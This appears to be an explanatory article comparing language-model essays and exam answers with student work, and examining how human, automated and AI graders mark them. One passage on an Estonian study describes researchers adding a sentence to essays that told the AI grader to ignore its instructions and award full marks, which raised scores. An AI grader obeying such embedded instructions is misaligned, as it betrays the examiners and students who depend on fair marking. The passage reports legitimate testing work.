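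This conclusion is based on testimony. The two organisations gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students between June and September 2026, according to Goldbach's *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026). Participants came from at least 127 institutions. McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026) lists round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews, and the Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) adds an online survey. The researchers also used published work, but they did not run their own marking experiment.

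UA.News' *England’s regulator calls for return to in-person exams due to AI*, which retells a report in The Guardian, says that participants described students who finished assignments in minutes with AI and got grades similar to those of classmates who had worked without it. Lecturers spoke of receiving many assignments that resembled one another in style and cited the same sources. These accounts are useful because they come from so many universities, and they agree with what Scarfe and colleagues measured in one. But they can't replace a measurement, because nobody graded the assignments blind or established how each student had written them.

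McVitty, who edits the higher education website Wonkhe, found the conclusions fairly obvious. She thought universities needed advice on how to change their assessments more than they needed another statement that they should.

The regulator's own answer is more supervision. It says that assessments designed to keep AI out, such as closed-book exams and presentations, will often be the most effective. Fleming and Harrison-Graves's *Making AI work for students* (2026) cites the University of Bath, which requires every assessment either to take place in a closed setting without AI or to assume that students will use it. The think tank Policy Exchange called for universities to end unsupervised remote exams at once, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026).

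The Reading researchers acknowledged that supervised exams would be a simple remedy, but they expected AI to become a normal part of assessment. Peter Scarfe told Times Higher Education that trying to detect AI was the wrong approach, and that students who could leave some of the legwork to a program might be free to think more deeply.

An unsupervised exam can also stop working when too many students get full marks. In 2026, 40 of the 86 students who took a take-home midterm at Brown University in the United States did so. Their scores alone can't establish who used AI, because an easy exam can also produce many perfect scores. Whatever the cause, the exam could no longer distinguish among those 40 students, nearly half the class.

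Anyone repeating the Reading test today would have trouble finding students to compare the AI with. HEPI (2026), a British think tank on higher education, surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates and found that 94% used generative AI to support assessed work, up from 53% in Freeman's report for the same think tank two years earlier. Although the figure includes students who only ask for explanations, a home exam would now largely compare AI scripts with scripts that AI had helped to write. A fair comparison would need students who wrote under supervision, with the same books and number of hours as the Reading students, and markers who received both sets of scripts without knowing which was which.

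## Course grades as models improved: Harvard, law schools and an economics midterm

Because teachers grade essays every term, anyone can in principle track the progress of language models by submitting each new model's work and recording the grade. A student and several professors did roughly this between late 2022 and 2026. The grades rose quickly at first, but by 2026 they had largely stopped rising at one law school, where the professors asked whether the models had reached a plateau.

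### Seven essays for Harvard

In Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, Maya Bodnick describes giving GPT-4 an assignment from each of seven courses in the summer of 2023, just after her first year at Harvard. She asked professors and teaching assistants to grade the essays, telling them that either she or the AI might have written each one, although GPT-4 had written them all. She also asked them to grade normally but ignore citations, which she had left out. GPT-4 wrote only about 750 words at a time, so Bodnick joined several answers to reach the required length but changed nothing else.

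| Course | Assignment | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics | Explain an economic concept creatively (300–500 words) | A |
| Macroeconomics | The same, at 800–1,000 words | A− |
| The American Presidency | One president's three greatest successes and failures (6–8 pages) | A |
| Conflict Resolution | A conflict in the writer's life and how to negotiate it (7–9 pages) | A |
| Intermediate Spanish | A letter to the activist Rigoberta Menchú (550–600 words) | B |
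| Latin American Politics | Causes of the region's presidential crises (5–7 pages) | B− |
| Seminar on Proust | Close reading of a passage (3–4 pages) | Pass |

Bodnick's article matches only five of the grades to courses. The A− and the pass belong to macroeconomics and the Proust seminar, almost certainly in that order, because Harvard gives no letter grades in its freshman seminars. The six letter grades average 3.57:

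(4.0 + 4.0 + 4.0 + 3.7 + 3.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 3.57

The average was 3.34 when the article first appeared, because it included a C for Harvard's first-year writing course. The editors deleted that grade after learning that the graduate student who had supplied both the assignment and the grade did not teach the course.

The graders liked GPT-4's prose more than its arguments. Several praised the writing, though the teaching assistant for Conflict Resolution thought it used too many adjectives and metaphors. That essay, which still got an A, applied the course's concepts to a quarrel with an invented roommate called Neil, who was secretly using AI for his assignments. Steven Levitsky, the professor for Latin American Politics, wrote that the essay for his course addressed none of the arguments for presidential systems, ignored economic factors, relied too much on leaders' charisma and chose a poor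 example in Venezuela.

Bodnick's graders knew they might be reading a machine's work, unlike the markers at Reading, and they had no student essays mixed in for comparison. Leaving out citations also let GPT-4 avoid the fault that would probably have lowered its grades most. The grades were for individual essays, not a year's work. Krause (2023), in *No, an AI could not pass “freshman year” in college*, quotes an earlier version of the article in which Bodnick said that most of the essays counted for about a quarter to a third of the course grade. GPT-4 did not take the exams or do the other work that made up the rest.

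### Easy A's

Bodnick also anticipated the objection that Harvard inflates its grades, so the test shows only how easy it is to get an A there. She replied that anyone who reads the essays will find them pretty good. She said Princeton and Berkeley grade more strictly and might have given B's and C's instead of A's and B's, but those are still passing grades.

This is a good defence of her main claim, that GPT-4 could pass, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 compared with the students. In a GBH interview, *Maya Bodnick passed her freshman year at Harvard. So did ChatGPT* (2023), she said its average was "definitely lower than the Harvard average", though she was still using the uncorrected 3.3. Half of GPT-4's letter grades were plain A's, somewhat below the share of A's among all final grades at Harvard College in the spring of 2025. By grades alone, GPT-4 looks like an ordinary or slightly weak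 Harvard student. Its three A's could mean that those essays were among the best in the class, or only that they were about as good as most.

A class rank would separate those possibilities, and American law schools come close to providing one. A law student's grade often depends mostly on a single final exam, which the professor marks on a curve. The typical essay question is a long story full of legal problems, and the student must spot them, state the rules and apply them to the facts.

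### ChatGPT in a law class

Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on four final exams at the University of Minnesota. One of the four authors generated the answers with a standard set of prompts and shuffled them in with the students' papers. The other three graded the essays without knowing which were ChatGPT's. They then removed ChatGPT's papers and recalculated the curve so that no student's grade suffered.

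| Exam | Format | Grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | Essays and multiple choice | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | Essays | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | Multiple choice | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | Essays and multiple choice | C− | 75th of 75 |

ChatGPT averaged a C+, which would have earned a student credit for the courses but also put them on academic probation. Its class ranks were much worse than its letter grades suggest, because Minnesota sets the average at about a B+ and doesn't require professors to give anything below a B. It got a B in constitutional law, for example, but nearly everyone else in the class did better.

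ChatGPT averaged the 17th percentile on the 12 essay questions and the 7th on the multiple-choice questions. Some essay answers beat the class average, including one on a highly technical rule about pension plans, while others were the worst in the class. ChatGPT generally stated the law correctly and organised its answers well. But in constitutional law it clearly identified only one of the five issues in the main question. In torts it wrote that liability would depend on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but did not examine whether the facts showed this.

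The comparison was demanding, since 99% of Minnesota's 2022 law graduates passed the bar exam on their first attempt. It was also fairer than Bodnick's, because the graders had real students' answers to the same questions and couldn't tell which paper was the machine's. However, they had designed the study and knew that one of the papers was machine-written.

### Maryland, 2023 to 2026

Professors at the University of Maryland have come closest to following the models over several years. In autumn 2023, they found that GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, would have earned grades from B+ to D on their finals. In spring 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and six colleagues repeated the exercise with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) lists o3's eight grades as three A+'s, an A, an A−, two B+'s and a B.

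o3 got the B in administrative law, where its training data did not include the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that required judges to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. It got one of the B+'s because the professors forgot to give it a key part of the instructions. Neither grade is much evidence of how well o3 could reason or write.

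The professors used the same curve as for their students, but they knew they were marking o3 and might have been too generous or too strict. Still, the improvement in three semesters, from grades between D and B+ to grades between B and A+, is probably too large for bias alone to explain. For the next round, the professors planned to disguise the model's answers by having the registrar paste them into the ordinary exam software and by telling the model to make occasional spelling mistakes, as hurried students do.

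In the spring of 2026 the Maryland group tested GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, and let it reason for longer than o3 had. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) lists its grades as two A+'s, three A's, a B+ and, separately, two more A's, presumably a misprint for A−. The professors concluded that GPT-5.5 had not noticeably outperformed o3 and had arguably done worse. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* gave the answer "Maybe not". The professors thought the result might fit a pattern on other legal tests, but warned that it could be noise in a small sample.

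Whether GPT-5.5 did worse depends on how one counts. If an A+ is worth 4.3 points and the doubtful grades are A−'s, the averages are:

o3: (3 × 4.3 + 4.0 + 3.7 + 2 × 3.3 + 3.0) / 8 = 3.78

GPT-5.5: (2 × 4.3 + 3 × 4.0 + 2 × 3.7 + 3.3) / 8 = 3.91

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than o3 by this measure. The professors' argument that performance declined depends on leaving out o3's grades in administrative law and in the exam with the missing instructions. Leaving them out raises o3's average to 3.98, but it removes two of o3's three lowest grades and none of GPT-5.5's, which biases the comparison in o3's favor.

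Eight exams are too few to settle the matter either way. The standard deviation of the grades is about 0.53 for o3 and 0.34 for GPT-5.5, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

√(0.53² / 8 + 0.34² / 8) ≈ 0.22

The measured gain of 0.14 is smaller than that. If the exams are treated as independent samples, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about a third of a grade point to a gain of about 0.6, nearly the distance from a B+ to an A. The test could easily have missed a gain that most teachers would call a clear improvement.

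### An economist's midterm

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, was initially sceptical when friends told him that AI could already beat most economics students. He gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm and reported the result in January 2023 in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. The exam had six statements to judge true or false and explain, worth 10 points each, and two short-answer questions worth 20 each. He had expected a C−, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without much understanding. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100. Caplan gives a D for 25 to 34 points and an A for 60 or more.

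One statement was that mechanics' wages will rise if the government starts licensing them and their work gets no better. Caplan's answer is that licensing reduces the supply of mechanics while demand stays the same, so wages go up. ChatGPT called the statement false, suggested that licensing might increase the supply, and got no points.

Caplan then made a bet with Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI. Under the terms Caplan published in *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. An A− counts. Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's, and Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if an exam or its grading seems unfair. The loser pays $500, and Barnett handed over his $500 in advance. Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of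 new technologies fall far short of their promise.

After GPT-4 came out that March, a reader named Collin Gray gave it the labor exam, and Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, scored the answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. GPT-4 still scored only 3 out of 10 on the mechanics. Its largest gain was on a question about inflation and the minimum wage, where the score rose from 6 to 17 out of 20. ChatGPT had answered that a falling real minimum wage would put low-paid workers' jobs at risk, while GPT-4 correctly answered that it could lead employers to hire more of them.

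Caplan first thought that his blog post, which included the answers, was in the training data. Friends assured him that it was not, but he tested the idea anyway with the midterm for a new public policy course, for which he had no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

None of this grading was blind, but Caplan had bet $500 on a low score and publicly predicted one, so any bias probably worked against GPT-4. Readers had a stronger complaint that some of the points seemed to reward agreement with Caplan, whose views a student would have known from his lectures. For example, he took five points off an answer about universal basic income partly because it did not say that the real purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided.

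Barnett had separately run the labor exam on GPT-4 and marked it himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan. *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* reports a total of 66, also an A. The marks for single questions varied much more than the totals. Asked whether problems in the credit market should make a selfish person keener to stay in school, GPT-4 answered "false" in Caplan's run and got 4 out of 10, but answered "true" in Barnett's and got 10. The two answers on the minimum wage were rather similar, but Caplan gave 17 points and Barnett gave 8.

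The bet itself runs to its 2029 deadline. Caplan did not concede when GPT-4 got its first A, and put his chance of winning at 10–15%, by luck. If an AI has the same independent chance *p* of an A on each exam, Barnett's chance of winning is:

6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

For Barnett to have an 85–90% chance of winning, *p*, the chance of an A on any one exam, has to be about 0.9. Within about three months, Caplan had gone from doubting that an AI could do this by 2029 to those odds. GPT-4 had already earned an A on both of the midterms he had marked, so Barnett is very likely to win.

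Steven Landsburg, another economist, whose writing Caplan had quoted in one of his exam questions, got a quite different result from the same model. He tested it on nine questions from recent finals in his second-year course at the University of Rochester. ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*.

### Which grades can be compared

| Model | Date | Test | Result |
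|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | December 2022 version | Four Minnesota law finals | B to C− |
| ChatGPT | January 2023 | Caplan's labor midterm | 31/100, D |
| GPT-4 | Spring 2023 | Caplan's labor midterm | 73/100, A |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Caplan's public policy midterm | 74/90, A |
| ChatGPT | 2023 | Landsburg's exam questions | 0/90 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Landsburg's exam questions | 4/90 |
| GPT-4 | Summer 2023 | Seven Harvard essays | A to B−, and a pass |
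| GPT-4 Turbo | Autumn 2023 | Maryland law finals | B+ to D |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | Eight Maryland law finals | A+ to B |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Eight Maryland law finals | A+ to B+ |

A Maryland law final is harder to do well on than a first-year Harvard essay, and the professors grade it on a curve, so the lower grades in the table for the second half of 2023 don't mean that AI got worse.

Only in Caplan's labor midterm and Landsburg's questions do the grader and the questions stay the same while the model changes. Caplan's comparison is the most informative in the table. He marked the same eight questions with the same answer key a few months apart, and the score more than doubled. But the answers were only a few sentences long, so the comparison is better evidence about economic reasoning than about essays.

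The Maryland tests used the same school and grading method each time, but new exams. Grading on a curve adjusts for a harder exam, because the students find it harder too, but not for a different mix of courses or a stronger class. The Minnesota and Harvard tests each covered a single model, so they can't show whether grades rose as models improved.

### After the A

A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer registers improvement. The letter grades on Caplan's exam became saturated with a single new model. GPT-4's 73 points earned an A, the same grade a perfect 100 would earn. Someone who gave the exam to every new model and recorded only the letters might get D, A, A, A, A and conclude that progress had stopped in the spring of 2023, even though scores could still have risen by 27 points.

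When a class is graded on a curve, an A+ doesn't show how far a model exceeds the best student. If the best student in a law class collects 150 points by spotting issues and applying rules, a model with 155 points gets an A+, and so does a model with 250. The professors described GPT-5.5's results as "far short of superhuman", which is fair, but even a transcript full of A+'s could not have shown that a model was superhuman.

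This explains part of the flat result at Maryland. On the three exams where o3 already had an A+, a better model could only match it or appear to get worse. But GPT-5.5 missed the top grade on six of the eight exams, so it had room to improve on those. Perhaps no model could have earned some of the missing points without the course material. At Minnesota, ChatGPT had kept discussing parts of constitutional law that the professor never taught. But when the Maryland group gave o3 one professor's full class notes, about 70,000 words, its answer got slightly worse. That was a single trial, and long prompts can themselves make a model's answers worse.

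GPT-5.5 had improved at other things. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that it led several rankings, with 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Its legal essays may have improved less than its programming, but we can't tell from eight letter grades, several of them at the maximum.

Multiple-choice tests have a more obvious maximum score. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* describes a model that answered every question correctly on a published version of the American law school admission test, so no later model can score higher on that version.

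An exam can only show progress among models that get some of it right and some of it wrong, so a harder exam can measure stronger models but is worse at distinguishing weaker ones. Landsburg's questions left GPT-4 with 86 points to gain, so they would have been useful for tracking later models. But they barely registered the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-4, which was 42 points on Caplan's exam.

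Another solution is to drop grades and ask which of two answers is better. Julian Nyarko of Stanford and colleagues had sixteen law professors write short answers to questions students might ask about contracts. The professors then judged anonymous pairs of answers, one by a colleague and one by an AI. In 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026).

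Even this figure would saturate if the human answers stayed the same. A common model of such contests gives each side a strength, *a* and *b*, and sets the chance that the first side wins at:

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the professors' strength is 1, an AI that beats them 75% of the time has a strength of 3. A successor that beats this AI 75% of the time has a strength of 9 and beats the professors 90% of the time. The next one, at 27, beats them 96% of the time. Each new model still beats its predecessor 75% of the time, but the gain in win rate against the professors shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6.

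Comparing the two models directly would therefore have been a better test of whether GPT-5.5 had improved on o3. The Maryland professors could have given both models the same new exams and chosen the better answers without knowing which model wrote them.

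## What graders and rubrics reward

Asking judges to choose the better of two answers avoids the ceiling on letter grades, but the result still depends on what the judges like. They may prefer an essay for its argument, or for its correct spelling, long words and confident tone. The same doubt applies to every mark in the earlier cases. Computer graders are a good place to start, because their makers had to specify exactly what would earn points.

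### High scores for nonsense

Automated essay scoring, the grading of essays by computer, dates from the 1960s. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) traces the idea to Ellis Page, who in 1966 separated the qualities teachers care about from the quantities a computer can count. Computers then couldn't tell whether a student had chosen apt words, but they could count the words that weren't on a list of common ones. Good writers tend to know more rare words, so the count could serve as a proxy for apt word choice.

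E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, works on the same principle. It measures a set of features and adds them up with weights:

score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a feature of the essay and each *w* is its weight. ETS chooses the weights that bring the total closest to the scores human graders gave to a large collection of student essays. The 2014 version had nine features, including grammatical errors, rarity of vocabulary and word length. For organisation and development, e-rater counts the essay's segments, which are roughly its paragraphs, and measures their average length, so longer essays tend to score higher.

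Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, built the BABEL generator with three undergraduates in 2014 to show what such a formula fails to measure. BABEL takes up to three keywords and produces roughly grammatical paragraphs full of long, rare words. An essay on theatre included the claim that "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration", and e-rater gave the essay 6 out of 6.

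Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. None scored below 4, and 16 got a 6. Length clearly helped, since 14 of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. Perelman reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two BABEL essays on the same keywords. By contrast, an advocate of automated scoring reported that several early programs gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

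ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) confirmed the problem on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They collected 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. They explain that e-rater evaluates each feature's value without checking whether the values make sense together. ETS had fitted the formula to human writing, but BABEL's vocabulary was so strange that its scores for word rarity didn't overlap at all with those of real essays that had earned similar totals.

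BABEL would do little damage in a real exam. Candidates can't run it in the exam room, and on the GRE a human also reads each essay. ETS usually discards e-rater's score if it is far from the human's. Cahill and colleagues also trained a program to recognise BABEL essays, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays by real candidates, and human graders had already given 89 of those the lowest score or no score. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center allows that BABEL's essays may be "bad faith writing", but calls scoring by a program that can't understand an argument "bad faith assessment".

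Perelman replies that students can exploit the formula without BABEL by padding their essays and memorising rare words. The evidence for this is mixed. In an earlier ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman thinks 5% was too little to matter. His claim has better support from essays by candidates in mainland China, which e-rater scored more than half a point higher on average than human graders did. ETS's own researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long, polished passages, which a person would recognise as slightly off topic.

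Perelman compares a proxy to a private library, which suggests a well-read owner even though an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot. Correct spelling and smooth transitions similarly suggest a careful student, but a language model supplies both in every essay. Its essays make sense, unlike BABEL's, and have done well with human graders. It is still uncertain how much of a human grader's mark is due to this polish.

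### Sixteen criteria in Korean

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, break down essay scores to see where the points came from. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature graded 30 argumentative essays in Korean, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School pupils wrote six of the essays, and four models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each. The models averaged 71.79 points, 18.35 more than the pupils' 53.44. Each grader gave every model a higher average than the pupils.

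Grouped by subject, the criteria give these averages:

| Criteria | Points available | Pupils | Models | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.3 | 10.0 | +4.7 |
| Suitable register (level of formality) | 5 | 1.4 | 4.9 | +3.5 |
| Sentence construction and accurate words | 15 | 11.7 | 14.1 | +2.5 |
| Thesis, evidence and counterarguments | 30 | 15.7 | 24.8 | +9.1 |
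| Organisation | 10 | 5.4 | 9.1 | +3.6 |
| Natural phrasing and lack of repetition | 10 | 8.1 | 6.9 | −1.2 |
| Creativity | 20 | 5.8 | 2.0 | −3.8 |

All 72 ratings of the models' spelling were at the maximum, as were 70 of the 72 for register. Without those two criteria, the lead shrinks to:

18.35 − 4.72 − 3.47 = 10.16 points out of 85

Taking out sentence construction and accurate words as well leaves:

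10.16 − 2.15 − 0.31 = 7.70 points out of 70

More than half of the lead therefore came from mechanical criteria. The rubric's design made this likely, because it gave expression 50 of its 100 points, whereas the national framework it was adapted from gives expression 10 of 45. But the models still led by 11% of the available points after all the mechanical criteria were removed, mainly because they stuck to a thesis, gave more evidence and dealt better with objections.

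The pupils did best on creativity. Eight of the 18 ratings of their essays found the content creative, compared with ten of 72 for the models. However, the readers agreed much less about creativity than about anything mechanical. The single-reader intraclass correlation was 0.61 for the total score and only 0.19 for creative content. One reader thought Qwen2's essays were more creative than the pupils'. The readers also disagreed about whose Korean sounded natural. One put every model above the pupils, and another put the pupils above every model. The scores are weak evidence that people write more original essays, and three other readers could easily have reversed the result.

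The comparison also included no university students, only two pupils each from elementary, middle and high school. The models led by 24.75 points in elementary school, 21.67 in middle school and 8.63 in high school. Older students might have closed the gap entirely, but this is a guess because the sample is so small.

The grading also wasn't properly blind. The readers had helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier batch of essays, and they recorded a guess about each author as they graded. If they thought they could recognise a machine's writing, this may have influenced their scores, especially for creativity.

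### Full marks from a relative

The most lopsided result comes from a side test in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied whether language models could help grade Estonia's national exams. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays in Estonian for the final-year exam, on free speech, hate speech and minorities. Nineteen got all 27 points, and the other lost one point for spelling. The 764 students who sat a trial version of the exam averaged 13.95. One of their two human graders gave full marks to seven essays and the other to two, but no essay got full marks from both.

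GPT-4.1 both wrote and graded the 20 essays, and no person marked them. Its grading was lenient, giving the real students 18.2 on average, over four points more than the human graders had. It still scored the machine essays almost nine points higher than the students' essays. The main difficulty is that a model will probably give high marks to essays with the same features it uses when asked to write a good one. The researchers had also given the model the grading criteria, reworded as advice, for writing the essays. All 20 essays answered the same prompt, so they are closer to one success than to 20 separate ones.

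The team also found another reason to distrust the grader. They added a sentence to 100 essays by younger students, telling the program to ignore its instructions and award the maximum score. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and by as much as 16. By comparison, BABEL needed at least a few hundred words of nonsense to fool e-rater. Karjus and colleagues point out that a human checking the grades would probably notice such a sentence, and that developers are working on defences.

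### Three models mark 761 psychology essays

Essays that universities have already marked make it easier to judge whether AI grades can replace human ones. In a study led from the University of Cambridge, Corsi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 761 psychology essays to mark, drawn from exams and coursework at three universities. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the AI mark fell in the same degree class as the human one for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays.

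Those percentages should be compared with the result of giving every essay an upper second, a mark in the 60s. This would have matched the human markers' grade 53% of the time at Cambridge and about 36% of the time at Manchester Metropolitan, where it would have been right slightly more often than the AI. The models' marks there still reflected quality to some extent, because they put the essays in a somewhat similar order to the human markers. The best of them reached a rank correlation of 0.43, against 0.67 for the best model at Cambridge.

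Most of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan comes from larger errors on essays of the same class, for reasons the study couldn't identify. The university suggested that Cambridge students' narrower range of grades caused the difference, but the full paper shows that Nottingham's marks had the narrowest range and that the mix of grades explains only about an eighth of the difference between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan.

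All three models pulled marks towards the low 60s. When human markers put two essays ten points apart, the models put them about three points apart. They marked firsts 11.9 points too low on average and essays below 50 about 11.6 points too high. Warning the models about this in the prompt didn't improve their accuracy. Neither did giving them the university's full rubric, which made Gemini noticeably less accurate.

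Some of this would happen with human markers too. An essay with a very high mark has usually had a bit of luck with its marker, and a second marker will tend to be less impressed. Suppose two markers' marks have a correlation of 0.6 and the average mark is 63.5, as it was for these essays. The expected second mark for an essay that first got 75 is:

63.5 + 0.6 × (75 − 63.5) = 70.4

A second human grader would therefore take off nearly five points. The models took off more than twice as many, so they are harsher than a human grader, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

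Using several models didn't help much. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the essays, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. A second chatbot that confirms the first one's grade may be making the same mistake, which is another reason to discount the Estonian result.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues at Cardiff University also found that marks clustered toward the middle when two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays (*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, 2026). The average marks looked plausible, but ChatGPT's mark on a single criterion could differ from the human marker's by as much as 40 points.

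### Length, vocabulary and "style over substance"

According to the Cambridge announcement, the models reward "style over substance" by giving higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Human graders share this tendency in part. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each essay, reduced them to six components, and checked how well each component predicted the marks.

The paper's coefficients can be turned into marks. The researchers scaled every feature to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 33, and the vocabulary component accounts for 24.1% of it. Human marks rose by 0.58 for each unit of that component. An essay whose vocabulary was one standard deviation richer than average therefore got about:

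0.58 × √(0.241 × 33) ≈ 1.6 extra marks

The same calculation for the three components that mattered most gives:

| One standard deviation more of | Human marks | Combined AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and varied vocabulary | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Length and density of information | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| Sentence complexity | 0.0 | +0.9 |

Human markers and models both gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with richer vocabulary. Only the models gave higher marks to essays with more complicated sentences. These are correlations, and the human markers may not have been rewarding length or vocabulary in themselves, since students who have read more usually have more to say and a larger vocabulary.

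Overall, the models did rely more on surface features than human graders. The components, together with the university an essay came from, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Part of the gap arises because human marks contain more random disagreement, which surface features can't predict. If only 60% of the variation in human marks is stable, the surface features explain 11.1 / 0.6 = 18.5% of the stable part, which is still below the 32% to 36.5% for the individual models.

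Language models don't always give longer essays higher marks. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models grade essays by American school students and by undergraduates learning English. Compared with human graders, the models gave higher marks to short, undeveloped essays that answered the question, and lower marks to long, well-developed ones with minor spelling or grammar errors. In one set, every essay that got full marks from humans contained at least one error that checking software could find. The human graders seem to have cared more about development than correctness, which should limit the marks they give a machine-written essay that is correct but undeveloped.

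### What human readers agree on

Human graders are imperfect, but they agree with each other more than current models agree with them. Mathew and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, counts large disagreements more heavily, and equals 1 when graders always agree. Two human graders of the American school essays reached 0.72. No model scored above 0.30 with a human grader on the same essays, or above 0.34 on the essays by the English learners.

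Even so, many individual grades are unreliable. In Estonia, two examiners grade each final-year essay without seeing each other's scores, and a third steps in if the scores differ by more than 30%. A third examiner was needed for 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher score. Students who appeal presumably have better cases than most, but trained examiners who follow an official rubric can clearly give an essay the wrong grade.

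People find it easier to agree on which essay is better. The Académie de Besançon's *Bilan atelier evaluation notation Mirbeau* (2023) describes a workshop in which four markers ranked four answers to a philosophy question from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam, on whether knowledge harms sensibility. Three markers produced the same order, and the fourth swapped only the top two. The answers differed greatly in quality, which made them easy to rank, but the markers still didn't all agree on which was best.

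A fair contest between a person and a chatbot also needs essays that look alike on the page. Le Figaro's *Épreuve du bac de philo* (2023) describes plans for ChatGPT and the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven to answer that morning's baccalaureate question in one hour instead of the usual four. Someone would copy out both answers by hand before the judges read them. Copying them is a sensible precaution, but a contest with one essay from each side couldn't show much, whoever won.

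A grade also gives little information about how two essays differ. Jiang and Hyland's *Does ChatGPT Write Like a Student?* (2025) compared 145 argumentative essays by British university students with 145 by ChatGPT, counting the devices writers use to address their readers. The students used more of these devices and more kinds of them, such as questions and personal asides, while ChatGPT relied more on appeals to what everyone supposedly knows. Their companion study, *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), found ChatGPT's essays coherent and logically organised but impersonal, with fewer hedges ("perhaps"), fewer boosters ("clearly") and fewer signs of the writer's attitude.

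Jiang and Hyland counted features and did not award marks, so their results don't show that the students wrote better essays. An aside may win a reader over or add nothing. Some rubrics penalise a personal voice. The Korean rubric gave no points for register to an essay that sounded too colloquial, and the pupils lost 3.5 points relative to the models as a result. Someone reading for pleasure might have liked the same informality.

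### Is the rubric too weak, or the same for everyone?

Critics of AI essays can reasonably say that language models exploit weak rubrics. In Korea, the models got full marks for spelling, and in Estonia, GPT-4.1 was given the grading criteria before it wrote. Karjus and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their own experiment, which they think shows how far rubrics describe features of a finished text that a model can be told to optimise. They warn against treating the experiment as a contest between model and student, since the students were writing under time pressure and stress.

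But students are graded by the same rubrics, and many of them also know the criteria. A student keeps a first-class mark even if clear paragraphs helped to earn it. If a marker gives a student and a model 65 each under the same rubric, both texts have met the university's standard for a 65. Requiring originality only from the model would hold it to a standard that many students don't meet. In ten of the 18 ratings in the Korean study, raters found nothing creative in the content of the pupils' essays either.

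This defence applies only to the text. As with GPT-4's exam scores, equal marks don't show that the student and the model understand the subject equally well.

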